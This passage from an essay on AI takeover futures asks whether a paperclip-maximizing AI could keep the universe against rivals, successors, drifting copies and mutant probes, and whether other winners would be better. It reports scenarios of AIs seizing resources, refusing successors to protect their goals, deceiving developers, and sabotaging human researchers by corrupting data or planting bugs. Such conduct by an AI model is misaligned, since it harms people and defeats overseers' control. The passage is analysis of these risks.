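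The advantage also takes time to build up. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* predicts that battles between spacecraft will favor the attacker, and suggests that a new arrival might need about 20 years to build even a basic swarm. If two AIs from Earth launched probes a year apart at the same speed, the second AI's probes would reach every star a year after the first AI's, long before the first AI had any real defenses there. The two might therefore fight at every star.

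An AI from Earth would probably meet an alien civilization only after both had held their borders for a very long time. Defense is most likely to succeed in that situation, so an AI that reached a galaxy millions of years before a more capable civilization could plausibly keep it.

### Weapons that could destroy everything

A strong defense would be useless against a weapon that destroyed everything around it, such as vacuum decay, the usual example. Physicists think empty space may not be in its most stable state. If some event pushed a small region into a more stable state, a bubble with different physical laws would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy all matter it reached. Nobody knows whether any technology could trigger vacuum decay.

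If one could, a small group might be able to destroy an enormous civilization. The reader who thought that defense would probably win mentioned this as an exception, because preventing it could require guards everywhere. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* supposes that one star system in a million would set off such a disaster, by accident or on purpose. Among a billion independent systems, about a thousand would then do so, and the chance of none doing so would be practically zero. The essay's author is about 60% sure that dangers on this scale are real and would eventually destroy a galaxy of independent civilizations.

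A vast, wealthy civilization might discover such a weapon before a tiny one did, and could then ban it. But on distant worlds the ban would be only as reliable as the guards already there, because a warning would arrive barely ahead of the bubble. Any AI that cares about the long term therefore has a reason to control all the space it can reach, or at least to agree on inspections with whoever controls the rest.

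Such a weapon also doesn't help a more general system take the universe from a less general one. A weak rival could use it to demand a share, but carrying out the threat would leave both sides with nothing.

### One victor or several?

The race between developers is close, so it is plausible that no single AI would win. Several might agree to divide the solar system, and later the galaxies, and their agreement could be as permanent as rule by one AI. *What is lock-in?* reports an early definition of lock-in by Riedel that requires a single decision-maker with stable values. The later definition in *AGI and Lock-in* requires only that far fewer long-term outcomes remain likely after some event, which could be a treaty between AIs.

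To make the treaty last, the parties could design an AI whose goal was to enforce it, and build all their weapons and soldiers to obey it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests this for countries, and it would also suit rival AIs. Neither side would need to trust the other's intentions, but both would need to read an AI's goals directly from its network, which nobody can yet do reliably. If two separated branches later met, they could settle disputes by a procedure they had stored before parting.

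A single victor would not need armies along its borders, and it could search everywhere for dangerous weapons. But any mistake in its judgment would affect everything it owned. Under a treaty, each AI would have to devote some resources to defense and inspection, though a bad decision by one might ruin only its own share.

An alliance might also break up once it had excluded everyone else. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. If growth speeds up with size, 51 of them could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 far behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If a bare majority broke away each time, only two people would be left after seven rounds. Anyone who expected this would have a reason to oppose the first exclusion, because they couldn't be sure of being among the last two. Forethought replies that a shared ideology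 or a binding promise could hold the alliance together. AIs with different goals would have to rely on a binding promise, because they would have no shared ideology.

If defense is as strong as its supporters believe, how the stars were first divided would matter more than how capable each party later became. *Persistent Path-Dependence* compares several ways of dividing them. "Finders keepers" would give the stars to whoever had the most power when settlement began, while an auction would favor whoever was richest then. A more capable AI that appeared a century later could buy territory or receive it as a gift, but it couldn't take any by force.

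## Would the AI be displaced by its own successors and copies?

An AI that has shut out every outside rival can still lose control to something it built. To become more capable, it may have to create a new AI or retrain its own network, and either could produce a mind with different goals. It must then decide, as its makers did, whether to switch on something it may be unable to control.

### A paperclip AI that refuses more power

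Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, uses economic theory to work out what a paperclip AI would decide. His model is a "jungle economy", in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. People have strengths from 0 to 1, and f(s) describes how much the people of strength s own. If the AI raises its own strength to y at a cost of c(y), it has this much left for paperclips:

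∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI keeps getting stronger as long as the next person's property is worth more than the extra strength needed to take it. Suppose everyone owns the same amount and the total is 1. If c(y) is y²/4, the AI does best by taking everything, which leaves 75% of the total for paperclips. If c(y) is y², it does best by taking half, which leaves 25%.

So far, Gans has treated strength as a tool the AI can acquire. He then assumes that an AI can improve only by employing other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in accumulating it. Such a specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and keep all the resources. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the specialist on, though it still employs research AIs because they can't seize anything. Without the specialist, the paperclip AI has to trade for its materials,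 so Gans concludes that its existence can't make people worse off.

The paperclip AI might try giving the specialist the goal of gathering resources for its employer. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain its job was finished, so it would keep accumulating power with resources its employer wanted for paperclips. He leaves open another objection, that an AI able to add power-seeking skills to itself while staying committed to its original goal would still take everything.

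The result also depends on the specialist being certain to betray its employer. If it might be loyal, and a loyal specialist would win everything for its employer, then an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible on average should switch it on whenever the chance of loyalty is greater than the share of resources the AI already holds. The risk of betrayal should therefore deter an AI much more after it has taken over than before. An AI that controls a millionth of the world's resources should accept any chance of loyalty above one in a million, while one that already owns the solar system should want near certainty.

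### Would AIs want to improve themselves?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, reaches a similar conclusion without Gans's two assumptions, which he considers contestable. Salib, a law professor, imagines that engineers reward an AI for making paperclips. The AI happens to make them by bending metal, so it comes to value bending. If it trains a successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The engineers would consider the successor an improvement, but it would be a powerful rival to the first AI for the world's metal.

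The first AI can copy its reward formula exactly, but its goal is something different, spread across billions of numbers in its network. It would have to learn to interpret those numbers before it could give the goal to a differently trained successor.

Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognizing the danger in doing so, and aligning the improved version. He expects them to recognize the danger first, because an AI that improves itself on purpose has to know that it has goals and that a more capable mind might have different ones. He expects alignment last, because there are many more ways to build a capable misaligned AI than an aligned one. AI progress would then stall at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

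If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, AIs could improve without a pause. But Salib points out that people would probably solve alignment soon too, since they can already improve AI.

He also argues that AIs could stop an arms race more easily than people can. There might be only a few of them at first, and they might be able to prove their intentions by showing one another their code. They could also hold back human researchers by corrupting data or planting bugs.

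In one tabletop exercise about the future of AI, the misaligned AIs refused to build a superintelligence because they doubted they could control it. People play the AIs in such exercises, so this is weak evidence about what real AIs would do.

### Why an AI might take the risk

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that can improve itself probably will, since more intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that intelligence is useful but disputes this conclusion, because he thinks the danger of self-improvement usually outweighs the benefit. His own conclusion is therefore weaker the more the AI can reduce that danger.

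The easiest way for an AI to reduce the risk of displacement is to copy itself exactly. A copy needs no new training, so its network is the same as the original's, and a million copies can do far more work than one. No single copy is stronger than the original, and Gans's control problem arises only when the new AI is stronger.

Salib replies that training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, so its goal might be "metal that I bend", which would make every copy a competitor. That is possible, but an AI could also learn the simpler goal of having more bent metal in the world. Salib regards faster hardware as another fairly safe improvement, though he adds that people might notice the AI building a chip factory, and that a mind running far faster than before might develop new priorities.

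An AI could also solve alignment for itself. It could test thousands of copies of a proposed successor and upgrade in small steps, although the risks of many steps add up. If each of 50 upgrades has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that the goal survives all of them is only 61%. If each has a 99.9% chance, it is 95%.

An AI that had already won would find it easier to control its successors and copies than a company in a race would. Forethought points out that a dominant institution could manage with workers of about human ability, and could check them with slow and wasteful methods because no competitor would overtake it in the meantime.

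An AI that still has competitors or owners may have no choice about building a successor. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* expects an AI to be able to take over the world before it can build a more powerful AI that shares its values. According to another comment there, developers will make their AIs work on better ones as soon as they can, whatever the AIs would prefer. AI progress has not plateaued so far, and based on OpenAI's figures, its base models appear to have improved faster since early 2026. This progress doesn't refute Salib's argument, because developers still decide what to build. An AI that cares only about its current task would have no reason to refuse to build a successor anyway.

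Competition also favors the least cautious AI, as Land argued. If 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to improve themselves and one goes ahead, that one soon becomes the most capable, unless the others stop it. It may have gone ahead because it had solved alignment or because it cared least about keeping its goal. A paperclip maximizer that is too cautious to build a more general system could therefore lose to one, as the objection predicts.

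### Governing at the speed of light

Once the AI spreads beyond the solar system, it can no longer make every decision centrally. A question from the Andromeda galaxy would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and the answer would take as long to return. Paperclips can't defend themselves, so something intelligent has to stay near them to deal with unforeseen threats. On Earth, financial firms already pay to place their computers next to a stock exchange because even a short delay loses them money.

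These local AIs could start out identical and soon become different. One near a flaring star learns things that one in a quiet asteroid belt doesn't need. Each has a reason to specialize, because routine decisions take fewer resources when it carries only locally useful knowledge. News also reaches different places in a different order, so two local AIs might disagree about what has happened. They could even go to war without any change in their goals, if each wrongly concluded that the other had become disloyal.

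Their goals could change too. Suppose the goal has a 1% chance of changing each time one generation of probes builds the next. After the three generations that Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches might need, about 97% of the lines of descent would still have the original goal. Practically none would after the 10,000 generations needed to cross the Milky Way in short hops. For 99% of the lines to keep the goal over that many generations, the chance of a change in each generation would have to be about one in a million.

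Direct launches don't remove the problem, because an AI that settles in a galaxy may go on learning there for billions of years.

### Errors in the machinery

Most quantitative work on copying errors comes from researchers who wondered why we see no alien probes in our solar system. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposes that such probes deteriorate over generations because each probe's slightly inaccurate tools make even less accurate tools for the next. This can happen even if the software is copied perfectly.

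In Kowald's illustration, each copy works 95% as well as its parent, so the nth generation works at a level of

S(n) = 0.95ⁿ

Probes take longer to reproduce as S falls, and they can't reproduce at all once it reaches 10%, which happens after 45 generations. With stars five light-years apart, the probes never get more than 225 light-years from home. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000.

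The limit depends heavily on the assumed 5% loss per copy. A lineage could last 10,000 generations if each copy lost no more than about 0.023%. But accuracy doesn't have to decline at all. Living cells use proteins to build the machinery that makes more proteins, and above a certain accuracy their error rate settles at a stable level. Machine tools have even improved from one generation to the next. In the nineteenth century, machinists made very flat metal plates without a flat plate to copy, by grinding three rough ones against each other in turn.

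Kowald agrees that engineers could avoid the breakdown, but doubts that they would bother. Less accurate probes are simpler and reproduce faster, and makers who live for a few thousand years at most have little interest in stars so distant that they would die before hearing back. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that wants paperclips everywhere and for all time. It might still apply to AIs in a close race, which could be tempted to send out quick, shoddy probes.

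### Errors in the stored goal

An AI can protect its data much more easily than its machinery. Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's case for lock-in, estimated how much redundancy would be needed to preserve data for a billion years. He started from a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, which gives a single bit only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without an error.

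Now suppose the computer keeps several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if two fail on the same day, which has a probability of about

3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻²²

With five copies, three have to fail on the same day. The table gives the results for a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data after a billion years, or 365 billion daily checks.

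| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit is wrong | Expected number of wrong bits in a petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 quadrillion |
| 3 | 1 in 4 billion | 2 million |
| 5 | 1 in 80 billion billion | 0.0001 |

Five copies are enough to make even one error unlikely. Finnveden suggests keeping five copies at each of five sites, 25 in total, in case an accident destroys a whole site. At the density of DNA, 25 petabytes would weigh about an eighth of a gram.

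A coasting probe might not have the power to check its memory every day. If it checked only once every thousand years, keeping nine copies of each bit would hold the chance of any error in a petabyte to 0.5%. Stronger radiation would require more copies or more frequent checks. This all assumes that the copies fail independently and that the probe can replace worn-out memory.

Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) suggests that a probe could also check its program against a checksum, a short number calculated from the original, and not start if they didn't match. Wiley compares runaway mutants to cancer. Filling the Milky Way takes about 100 billion replications. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer.

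The comparison is reassuring for one galaxy, but less so for the four billion that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach. Filling them all would take as many replications as there are cell divisions in about 40,000 human lifetimes. If about 40% of people get cancer, probes as reliable as human cells would produce some 16,000 cancer-like outbreaks. The AI would need to copy itself more reliably than human cells do, and the estimates for digital memory suggest that it could.

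### Probes that eat probes

A mutant might treat the other probes as raw material, since they contain refined metals and finished parts. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) simulates this in a network of 500 stars, using equations ecologists developed for animals such as foxes and rabbits. In these equations, predators multiply when prey is plentiful and die off when it becomes scarce.

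The two populations usually settle at a stable level, or rise and fall around one. Forgan concludes that predators can't explain why we see no probes, because too many of the originals survive. But an AI that owned the original probes could still lose most of them. With the values he uses for a single star that could support 20,000 original probes, the equations settle at about 430 predators and 1,000 original probes, 95% fewer than the star could support.

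Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, point out that a predatory probe could still mine asteroids, unlike a fox that starves without rabbits. Their equations for the numbers of original probes (x) and predators (y) are

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

α is the originals' growth rate, β is how fast predators eat them, and B is how often they mutate into predators. Predators grow at rate A by mining and at rate δ by eating originals, and they break down at rate γ. If A is greater than γ, the predators keep multiplying even when no prey is left. Once the predator population y exceeds (α − B)/β, the originals decline until they die out. The predators then spread about as fast as the originals would have.

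The expansion would survive, but the probes might stop pursuing the AI's goal. Chen and colleagues advise designers against a self-destruct command that triggers when a probe no longer recognizes the others as its own kind. They worry that a mutation could turn such a design into a predator that feeds only on the originals, which would slow the expansion. That advice makes sense for someone who wants as many probes as possible, but a paperclip maximizer should prefer a slower expansion to one that makes no paperclips.

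In both models, predators appear and the original probes have no effective defense against them. But intelligent probes could watch for mutants and destroy them while they were still few. Wiley adds that predators would struggle to catch an expanding front, because the original probes travel outward at full speed and the predators have to stop to reproduce. A predator could take over the space behind the front, but it would rarely reach the leading probes. Between galaxies it would have even less chance, because the first probes would already be on their way to every target.

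### Selection inside a single AI

A disloyal part can also spread without random mutation. People influenced by Nick Land use the name "Pythia" for a system whose only goal is more power, and some of them expect even a singleton to decay into one. They argue that a large AI contains many parts that behave somewhat like separate agents, and that the parts best at gaining influence will grow by taking it from the others.

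A mining system might get more machines by exaggerating how many it needs. If other systems copy whatever works, exaggeration spreads, although nobody wanted it to. A related idea, "substrate-needs convergence", is that machines vary, and the variations that last are those that happen to keep machines running and multiplying. The whole system would slowly come to serve the needs of its own hardware, even if no part of it sought power.

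Deliberate enforcement can contain this pressure if it removes power-seeking parts faster than they spread. Suppose one part in a million becomes power-seeking in each cycle of growth, and power-seeking parts multiply 1% faster than loyal ones. Left alone, they would outnumber the loyal parts within about 930 cycles. If inspectors catch and replace 10% of them in each cycle, they level off at about one part in 90,000. Catching more than about 1% per cycle would be enough to stop them from taking over.

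But inspection leaves behind the drifted parts that inspectors tend to miss, so the same inspection may catch fewer of them over time. Inspectors are also parts and can drift too. Regularly resetting parts to a stored original, as Forethought suggests, avoids some of this difficulty because it removes even unnoticed changes. But the AI then has to give up some of what those parts have learned, or check it before passing it on.

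Some people who take Pythia seriously don't think it is inevitable. They accept that a superintelligence could resist decay for a very long time by restoring earlier versions of itself and checking itself for drift. They are more pessimistic about a group of unreliable AIs that monitor one another.

In a discussion prompted by the forum post *The Control Problem*, one participant proposed that an aligned AI could design a successor with enough error correction that practically none of its copies would become corrupted before the end of the universe. Someone replied that this gives error correction "a magical quality" at levels of the system where it isn't available. The proposal is well supported for stored data, but the reply is right that a correct file doesn't guarantee correct behavior.

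### When the file is intact but its meaning changes

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but Forethought warns that correct processing could still change an AI's goals. The AI has to keep learning, and if its goals aren't separate from the rest of its thinking, a new fact or skill might alter them. It may also revise the concepts in which it expresses its goal. It would then have to translate the goal into the new concepts, which is a problem even if the translation takes few resources.

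Majority voting doesn't solve this, because it relies on the copies making different mistakes. Suppose an AI finds a convincing argument that a new structure, which takes half the resources to make, counts as a paperclip. If the argument is convincing because of a flaw in the way all the copies reason, a thousand copies will accept it as readily as one. If one question in a thousand triggers a flaw that all the copies share, voting can't bring the error rate below 0.1%.

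The AI could look for shared flaws by building judges with different designs, but it would need to be sure they all had the same goal. Forethought also suggests having one central source interpret the goal, so that everyone else only has to understand its rulings and want to follow them. Supervisors can check this more easily than whether every worker perfectly understands a complicated goal. A central source can also settle borderline cases, so that different parts of the system don't settle them differently and come into conflict.

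Communication delay limits how far a central source can govern. Each distant galaxy would need its own interpreters, and they might reach different conclusions about the same text. The AI could reduce this risk by deciding as many hard cases as possible before it launched anything. If it had no rivals, it could spend a million years on this and lose almost nothing.

An AI in a race would have to launch its probes before working out how its goal applied in hard cases. By the time the probes faced those cases, they would be in different galaxies, each with a perfect copy of the goal but too far apart to settle disagreements about what it meant.

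## If more general systems win, is the outcome any better?

A more general rival, a disloyal successor or a drifted copy might take the reachable universe from the AI that first seized Earth. This is comforting only if the new owner would be better. More general systems are expected to win because of their growth, speed and adaptability, and a system can have all of these without caring about anyone.

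### What would change for people on Earth?

The winner's identity matters to people on Earth only if the contest takes place while some of them are still alive.

A second AI might then save people, since even a faint preference for keeping them alive could be enough when sparing them takes few resources. But in a race between AIs, an AI would have to give up more to spare people, as Christiano warned, and each side has reason to attack power stations and factories that people also need. Unless one of the AIs is on humanity's side, their contest is more likely to harm people than to rescue them.

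*Less Capable Misaligned ASIs Imply More Suffering*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that among misaligned artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that eventually defeat humanity, weaker ones would cause more suffering than stronger ones. A very strong ASI might win within hours or days, before most people understood what was happening, while a weaker one would have to fight a long war with cruder methods.

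The post puts more weight on a second reason, that a weak AI would have to use living beings for whatever it couldn't build. People farm animals because they can't yet make meat and leather as cheaply in other ways. An AI might likewise keep people as workers, or use them to study human behavior. Developers also try to give their models preferences about people, so a misaligned AI might want some distorted version of human company. A weak AI would need real people for this, because it couldn't make the artificial substitutes that a strong one could. On this account, the worst case is an AI strong enough to win but too weak to do without people.

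The history of farming partly supports this. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, far more than before industrial farming, because better technology made animals cheaper to raise. But the United States had about 26 million horses around 1920 and has fewer than 7 million today, because engines do their work better. Progress in an AI's technology could therefore increase its use of people until it found a more efficient replacement.

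That period might be short, though, because an AI that kept improving would soon have enough robots. While it depended on people, they would also have some power over it, since they could sabotage the machines they ran. The post measures outcomes by suffering alone, so a quick extinction looks better than a long and miserable survival. Many people would choose to survive, at least if life were bearable.

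The post also sets aside how likely each AI is to win. Suppose a strong AI succeeds in 90% of its attempts to defeat humanity and a weak one in 20%. Even if the weak AI's victory would cause four times as much suffering, the expected suffering from its attempt is slightly lower (0.2 × 4 = 0.8, against 0.9), before counting the harm from failed attempts. The post accepts that a failed attempt might also frighten governments into preventing the next one, but doesn't estimate how well people would use such a warning.

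Its practical advice is to delay any failure of alignment until AIs are more capable. According to Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, however, AIs are more likely to end up deceiving their developers and working against them if they can do more of their reasoning where people can't read it. Greater capability could therefore make the failure more likely as well as quicker.

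Misaligned AIs may also rarely have any lasting use for people. *P(s-risks to contemporary humans)*, which discusses risks of suffering on an enormous scale (s-risks), argues that misalignment is much more likely to bring "mere extinction" than prolonged suffering for people alive today. It calls the overall probability uncertain, though, because nobody can predict an AI's final goal.

### How much would the far future be worth?

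In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) warns that evolution could keep producing complex, intelligent organization while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. In one of his scenarios, minds hand more and more of their work to specialized modules because this makes them more efficient, until no conscious mind is left. In *Superintelligence*, he compares the result to a Disneyland without children, because the civilization would have great wealth and advanced technology but nobody to enjoy them.

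Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits help future minds survive and multiply. His warning is a problem for anyone who takes comfort from the objection, because the long, open competition that is supposed to defeat the paperclip maximizer is also the process he fears would remove everyone who could benefit.

Soares expects nearly all futures run by misaligned AI to be close to worthless. He hopes for friendships with artificial minds and strange aliens, and for descendants whose values would astonish him. But he thinks a good future needs many particular ingredients that an AI is unlikely to acquire by accident. He ranks a future shaped by humanity with superintelligent help first, then one shaped by humanity alone, then by a random alien species, and last by a random misaligned AI. His rough intuition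 is that each step down this ranking loses a great deal of value.

Aliens come ahead of AIs in this ranking because evolution shaped them as it shaped us, so they are more likely to share some of our values. Soares considers whether developers could use competition to make AIs more like us, by raising many of them together in a large pen and rewarding them for multiplying. He expects this to achieve almost nothing, because the AIs would be built so differently from animals, and the pen would differ from our ancestors' world in ways that mattered.

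Pressman is more hopeful about AIs that start from human culture. He imagines a successor species that resembles us in temperament, keeps learning and finds similar things rewarding. He would call it an atrocity if that species killed us and settled the universe. But he would still give the resulting future perhaps 70% of the value people could have achieved, compared with none for a paperclip maximizer's future.

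He uses the 70% to compare two choices. In his example, a 30-year pause in AI development carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that permanently ends industrial civilization, while building AI carries a 10% chance that a successor species kills everyone. If we count only the far future and give a good outcome a value of 100%, the pause is worth 85% on average. Building AI is worth 97%, because the 90% chance of a good outcome adds 90% and the 10% chance of a successor species, valued at 70%, adds 7%.

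Pressman says he would choose the pause if the AI were a paperclip maximizer. His own figures don't support that, since building AI would still be worth 90%, more than the pause. The value he places on the successor species matters more when a takeover is more likely. On the same assumptions, if the winner makes paperclips, the pause is better once the chance of a takeover exceeds 15%. If the winner is the successor species, that chance has to exceed 50%. The calculation leaves out everyone now alive and assumes nobody builds a dangerous AI after the pause.

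Land's followers go further than Pressman, because they don't require the winner to resemble people. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that present-day human values are fragile, but doubts that all value is fragile. If value means richer thought, understanding, agency and beauty, lumpenspace sees no reason why only human brains could pursue it. In a later debate, lumpenspace added that a universe organized around growing intelligence could keep producing new kinds of value, whereas paperclips are only lifeless residue.

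Every value we know of came from some intelligent creature, but those creatures also had bodies, families and feelings, so we can't infer from their history what intelligence would produce without those things. Another defender of Land's view said in the same debate that people matter more than other animals largely because they think better. But this defender would not want an AI that tortured its victims to become smarter. Most people who value intelligence probably value other things too, and the disagreement is about how much of those other things they could give up.

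### Would consciousness survive?

Carlsmith worries more generally that two things that usually go together will stop doing so once something selects hard for only one of them. He compares consciousness to vacation: a very demanding employer gives workers only as much time off as keeps them productive, and extreme competition might similarly leave only as much consciousness as helps systems compete.

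*Technology will destroy human nature* illustrates this with Spiegelman's monster, a molecule from a 1960s experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put the RNA of a virus in a test tube with everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh tube. Shorter strands copied faster. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length, including the parts it needed to infect a cell. According to the post, technology will make many human traits just as unnecessary, and people who shed them will outcompete those who don't.

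However, the monster thrived only because the experimenters supplied its copying machinery. Systems that compete for galaxies would have to solve hard problems on their own, so they would stop being conscious only if they could solve those problems just as well without consciousness.

Carlsmith thinks consciousness might come with the ability to examine one's own thoughts and to model oneself and the world. If so, and if his growth-obsessed locusts were intelligent, a world they took over would contain a great deal of consciousness.

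Soares thinks consciousness is more likely an accident of our evolutionary history, and depends on a crude shortcut in how brains work. He gives about 90% odds that if people built hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. As an example of a powerful system that feels nothing, he imagines a time machine that performs random actions and restarts the universe until a chosen outcome occurs. The machine could fill space with paperclips without thinking, which shows that achieving difficult goals doesn't logically require consciousness. But a real competitor can't restart the universe after each mistake, so the example leaves open whether an efficient mind would be conscious.

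There could also be an outcome between these two. Human brains do much of their work unconsciously, and a winning civilization might similarly use conscious minds for a few difficult decisions and unconscious machinery for everything else. It would then be neither empty nor full of people in any sense we would recognize.

### Pleasure, kindness and variety

Carlsmith thinks an agent might feel pleasure whenever it gets what it wants, but he is less hopeful about pleasure than about consciousness. He also doubts that useful things are generally beautiful. A gazelle may be, but he sees little beauty in missiles or factories.

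Cooperation has a better chance, because even ruthless systems can gain from trade. But trade gives the strong no reason to be kind to those who have nothing to offer. Soares suggests that human kindness spread beyond the family because our ancestors depended on people who weren't close relatives, couldn't calculate exactly what each favor would earn them, and changed too quickly for evolution to narrow their sympathies again. A superintelligence could calculate this much better, so competition might eliminate compassion even if it preserves bargains between equals.

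An audience member at Carlsmith's talk suggested that competition can reward goodness, as it does when companies compete to please customers. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever can pay. An AI that wanted staples and another that wanted paperclips could trade profitably in a world with no conscious customers.

Variety may be the most likely of these goods to survive. Competitors that keep adapting to one another could form something like a changing ecosystem, which would be more interesting than endless paperclips. Pressman gives another reason to expect some variety. An AI that predicts each step from the last can get stuck repeating itself, so it needs a way to break the loop. Boredom may do this in people, and he guesses there is a 90% chance that AI successors would have a form of it that we would value.

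Pressman makes similar guesses about other qualities: 80% that the successors would be conscious, 90% that there would be many separate minds, 80% that they would avoid simply tampering with their own reward, and 90% that they would go on learning. If all five qualities were independent, the chance of the successors having all of them would be about 47%. They probably aren't, and his reasoning is about AIs that grow out of today's models, before a long competition has changed them.

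Even if we knew which qualities would survive, we would have to decide how to combine them into an overall value. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers whether the value of a future is the product of several factors. Suppose a locust world scores 90% for consciousness, 90% for variety and 5% for happiness. It is worth about 62% of the ideal if we average the scores, but only about 4% if we multiply them.

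Carlsmith thinks a locust world might be about as good as wild nature, which has beauty and diversity but also a great deal of pain. He also thinks such a world could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough for people not to let competition run unchecked.

### Could competition add suffering?

A paperclip maximizer's universe might contain suffering as well, because the AI would need intelligent guards near its paperclips. In an online discussion, one reader thought the guards might enjoy planning their defenses, live in constant anxiety or feel almost nothing, depending on their design. That reader preferred an empty universe to one full of anxious guards. Another reader suggested that the AI might keep its guards in torment if that made the paperclips more secure.

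The number of guards would depend partly on competition. An AI with no rivals could turn most of its matter into paperclips, while one with dangerous neighbors would need far more minds to guard against them. Competition could therefore produce more conscious beings without making their lives any better.

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the philosopher David Pearce argues that pain evolved because it helped our ancestors' genes to spread, and that technology will eventually allow all sentient life to do without it. That may be possible, but competing systems would give up pain only if the alternatives worked as well. If minds that suffered were slightly better at avoiding damage, a system that cared only about growth would build them. Carlsmith suggests that good agents could fall behind a system like that because they might refuse to use a winning strategy that depended on suffering or exploitation.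 He also expects such systems, which he calls "locusts", to fight wars.

A locust world could therefore be worse than a universe of paperclips with nobody in it, even though it is more interesting. To use invented figures, suppose it has an even chance of being worth 20% of the ideal future or of containing so much suffering that it is worth −30%. Its expected value is then −5%, while the paperclip universe is worth zero.

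### Which questions could evidence settle?

The table compares five possible winners (rows) under three theories of value (columns). We can learn which winner to expect only from evidence about AIs and consciousness, but we can't use that evidence to choose among the theories.

| What the winner creates | If happy conscious lives are what matter | If growing intelligence is what matters | If preventing suffering comes first |
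|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, with unconscious guards | Worthless | Nearly worthless | Acceptable |
| Paperclips, with miserable guards | Worse than nothing | Nearly worthless | Very bad |
| Growing intelligence without consciousness | Worthless | Very good | Acceptable |
| Growing intelligence with mostly happy minds | Good | Very good | Bad if some still suffer badly |
| Growing intelligence with mostly miserable minds | Worse than nothing | Very good | Very bad |

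Research could help answer some of the factual questions. Engineers could test whether artificial agents learn to avoid damage equally well from different kinds of signal, though they would also need to know which signals hurt. In the discussion of the guards, someone asked whether every negative reward in an AI's training counts as torment, and there is no generally accepted answer. Until there is one, we could forecast in detail which AI would win and still not know whether its victory would be better than paperclips.
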